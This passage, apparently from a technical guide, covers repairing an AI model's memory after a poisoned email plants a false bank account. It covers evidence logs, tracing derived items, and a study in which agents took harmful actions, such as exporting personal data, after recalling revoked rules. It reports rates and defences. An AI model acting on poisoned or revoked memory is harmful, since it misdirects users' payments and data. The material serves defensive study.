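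| Write to memory | Item and version, write channel, both labels, source items, whether the program copied, merged or summarised | Where did this item come from? |
| Recall | Query, items and versions returned, their order and status, whether the agent or the program started it | Did the model have the item in its context? |
| Proposed call | Tool, exact arguments, all recipients, items in the context | What could have influenced the call? |
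| Gate decision | Result, reason, version of the rules | Which control failed? |
| Approval | Exactly what the user saw and answered | Did Mara agree to this account? |
| Execution | Result, payment or message reference, time | What has to be reversed? |
| Revocation | Item, everything derived from it, who revoked it, when and why | Is the repair complete? |

The version number on each item matters because a later merge may overwrite its text. The log should also include the model's version and settings, because a replay without them might test a different agent.

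A log this detailed holds the most private data in the system, and it is one of the outbound paths the developer already had to list. The agent shouldn't be able to search or edit it, and few people should have access. If Mara asks the assistant to forget her treatment, the developer has to delete that text from the log too, but can keep the identifiers and links to confirm that every copy was deleted.

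### Removing an item and everything made from it

To repair the memory, the developer first suspends payments and outbound calls that depend on the suspect item, then follows the recorded links forwards. If each item links to everything the agent wrote while that item was in the context, anything reachable from the email's note might contain the false number. This set will probably include unaffected items, since Friday's summary also covers a dozen unrelated matters, but missing an affected item would leave the fault in place.

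A text search for the account number should follow, because some copies may have no recorded link. The search has to cover skills, configuration files and tools that store data, such as Mara's address book.

The next step is to list every action the agent took while one of these items was in its context. Someone has to check who received each payment and contact the bank if the money went to the wrong place. They also have to decide whether to correct each message or tell the person whose data it disclosed. The list should include the agent's answers too, because Mara may have acted on one herself.

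The developer should wait until then to revoke the original item and deal with the others. Deleting an affected summary would also lose the unrelated matters in it, so it is better to rebuild the summary from the evidence log without the bad email. The deletion tests in the Workday study showed that leaving old summaries alone doesn't work. A skill with the wrong account in one of its steps also needs rebuilding.

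Restoring a backup from before 3 March would be quicker, but it would remove everything Mara has told the assistant since then, and it wouldn't correct the address book or recover any money.

### Revoked items that still come back

Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and label it invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for audits. Marking an item as revoked helps only if the system uses the mark during recall. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this in five memory systems. The researchers gave each system an old rule that allowed something harmful and a new rule that forbade it. Some of these rules were about exporting personal data. The researchers then asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose what to do.

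They added the rules in two ways. In the direct test, they wrote both records in the system's own format, with the old one already marked as revoked where the system allowed it. In the indirect test, they supplied ordinary text about the change, as people usually do when correcting an assistant, and left the system to work out that the old rule no longer applied.

| Memory system | Direct test | Indirect test: revocations recorded |
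|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked rule, ranked first | 4 of 9 |
| mem0, default setting | Withheld it | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, with expired items allowed | Returned the revoked rule, ranked first | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible through its interface | 6 of 9, but hidden from the application |

In the two configurations that returned the revoked rule in the direct test, agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. One of these configurations was mem0 with its protective default switched off, so the figure measures how often agents took the harmful action after seeing a revoked rule, not how often mem0 users are exposed to one. All nine models took the harmful action, at rates between 15% and 60%, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. The agents received the text of both rules but weren't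 told which had been revoked, so they had no sound basis for choosing between them.

Filtering out revoked items in the store brought the rate to zero. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%. A check on the agent's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, even though the check had the text of the revoked rules. An explicit prohibition in the system prompt seemed to help more. Agents acted harmfully in 12.9% of trials when the scenario included a prohibition and 81.0% when it didn't, but the scenarios also differed in other ways.

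Origin labels don't catch this failure, because the old rule came from a trusted source. Mara's assistant would have the same problem if Norden really did change banks. The old account number was correct for years and also came from a trusted source, so a program that checks only a number's origin would still pay the old account.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for developers who can't change the memory system. It removes items marked as revoked, then withholds the older of any two facts that contradict each other. An early version treated the order of the search results as a sign of age. With one system that exposed no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. When the final version can't tell which fact is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict.

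In the indirect test, the guard stopped all harmful actions with mem0 but only reduced them from 364 to 315 of 810 trials with Zep. With cognee and Graphiti, the results were slightly worse than with no defence. The guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records across the six configurations. It can serve as a second check, but a filter in the store is far more dependable wherever the store exposes each item's status.

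Mara's developer can keep the false account number in the evidence log, where an investigator may need it, but remove it from everything that recall can search. If Mara wants a private fact forgotten, the developer has to delete it from both.

After the repair, the developer repeats the original test on a copy of the repaired store. A new session should not recall the false number, whether the tester asks about Norden's bank details, requests a payment or words the question differently. The test should include at least one more round of summarising, in case that restores the false number from a copy the repair missed. A payment to Norden's confirmed account should still go through.
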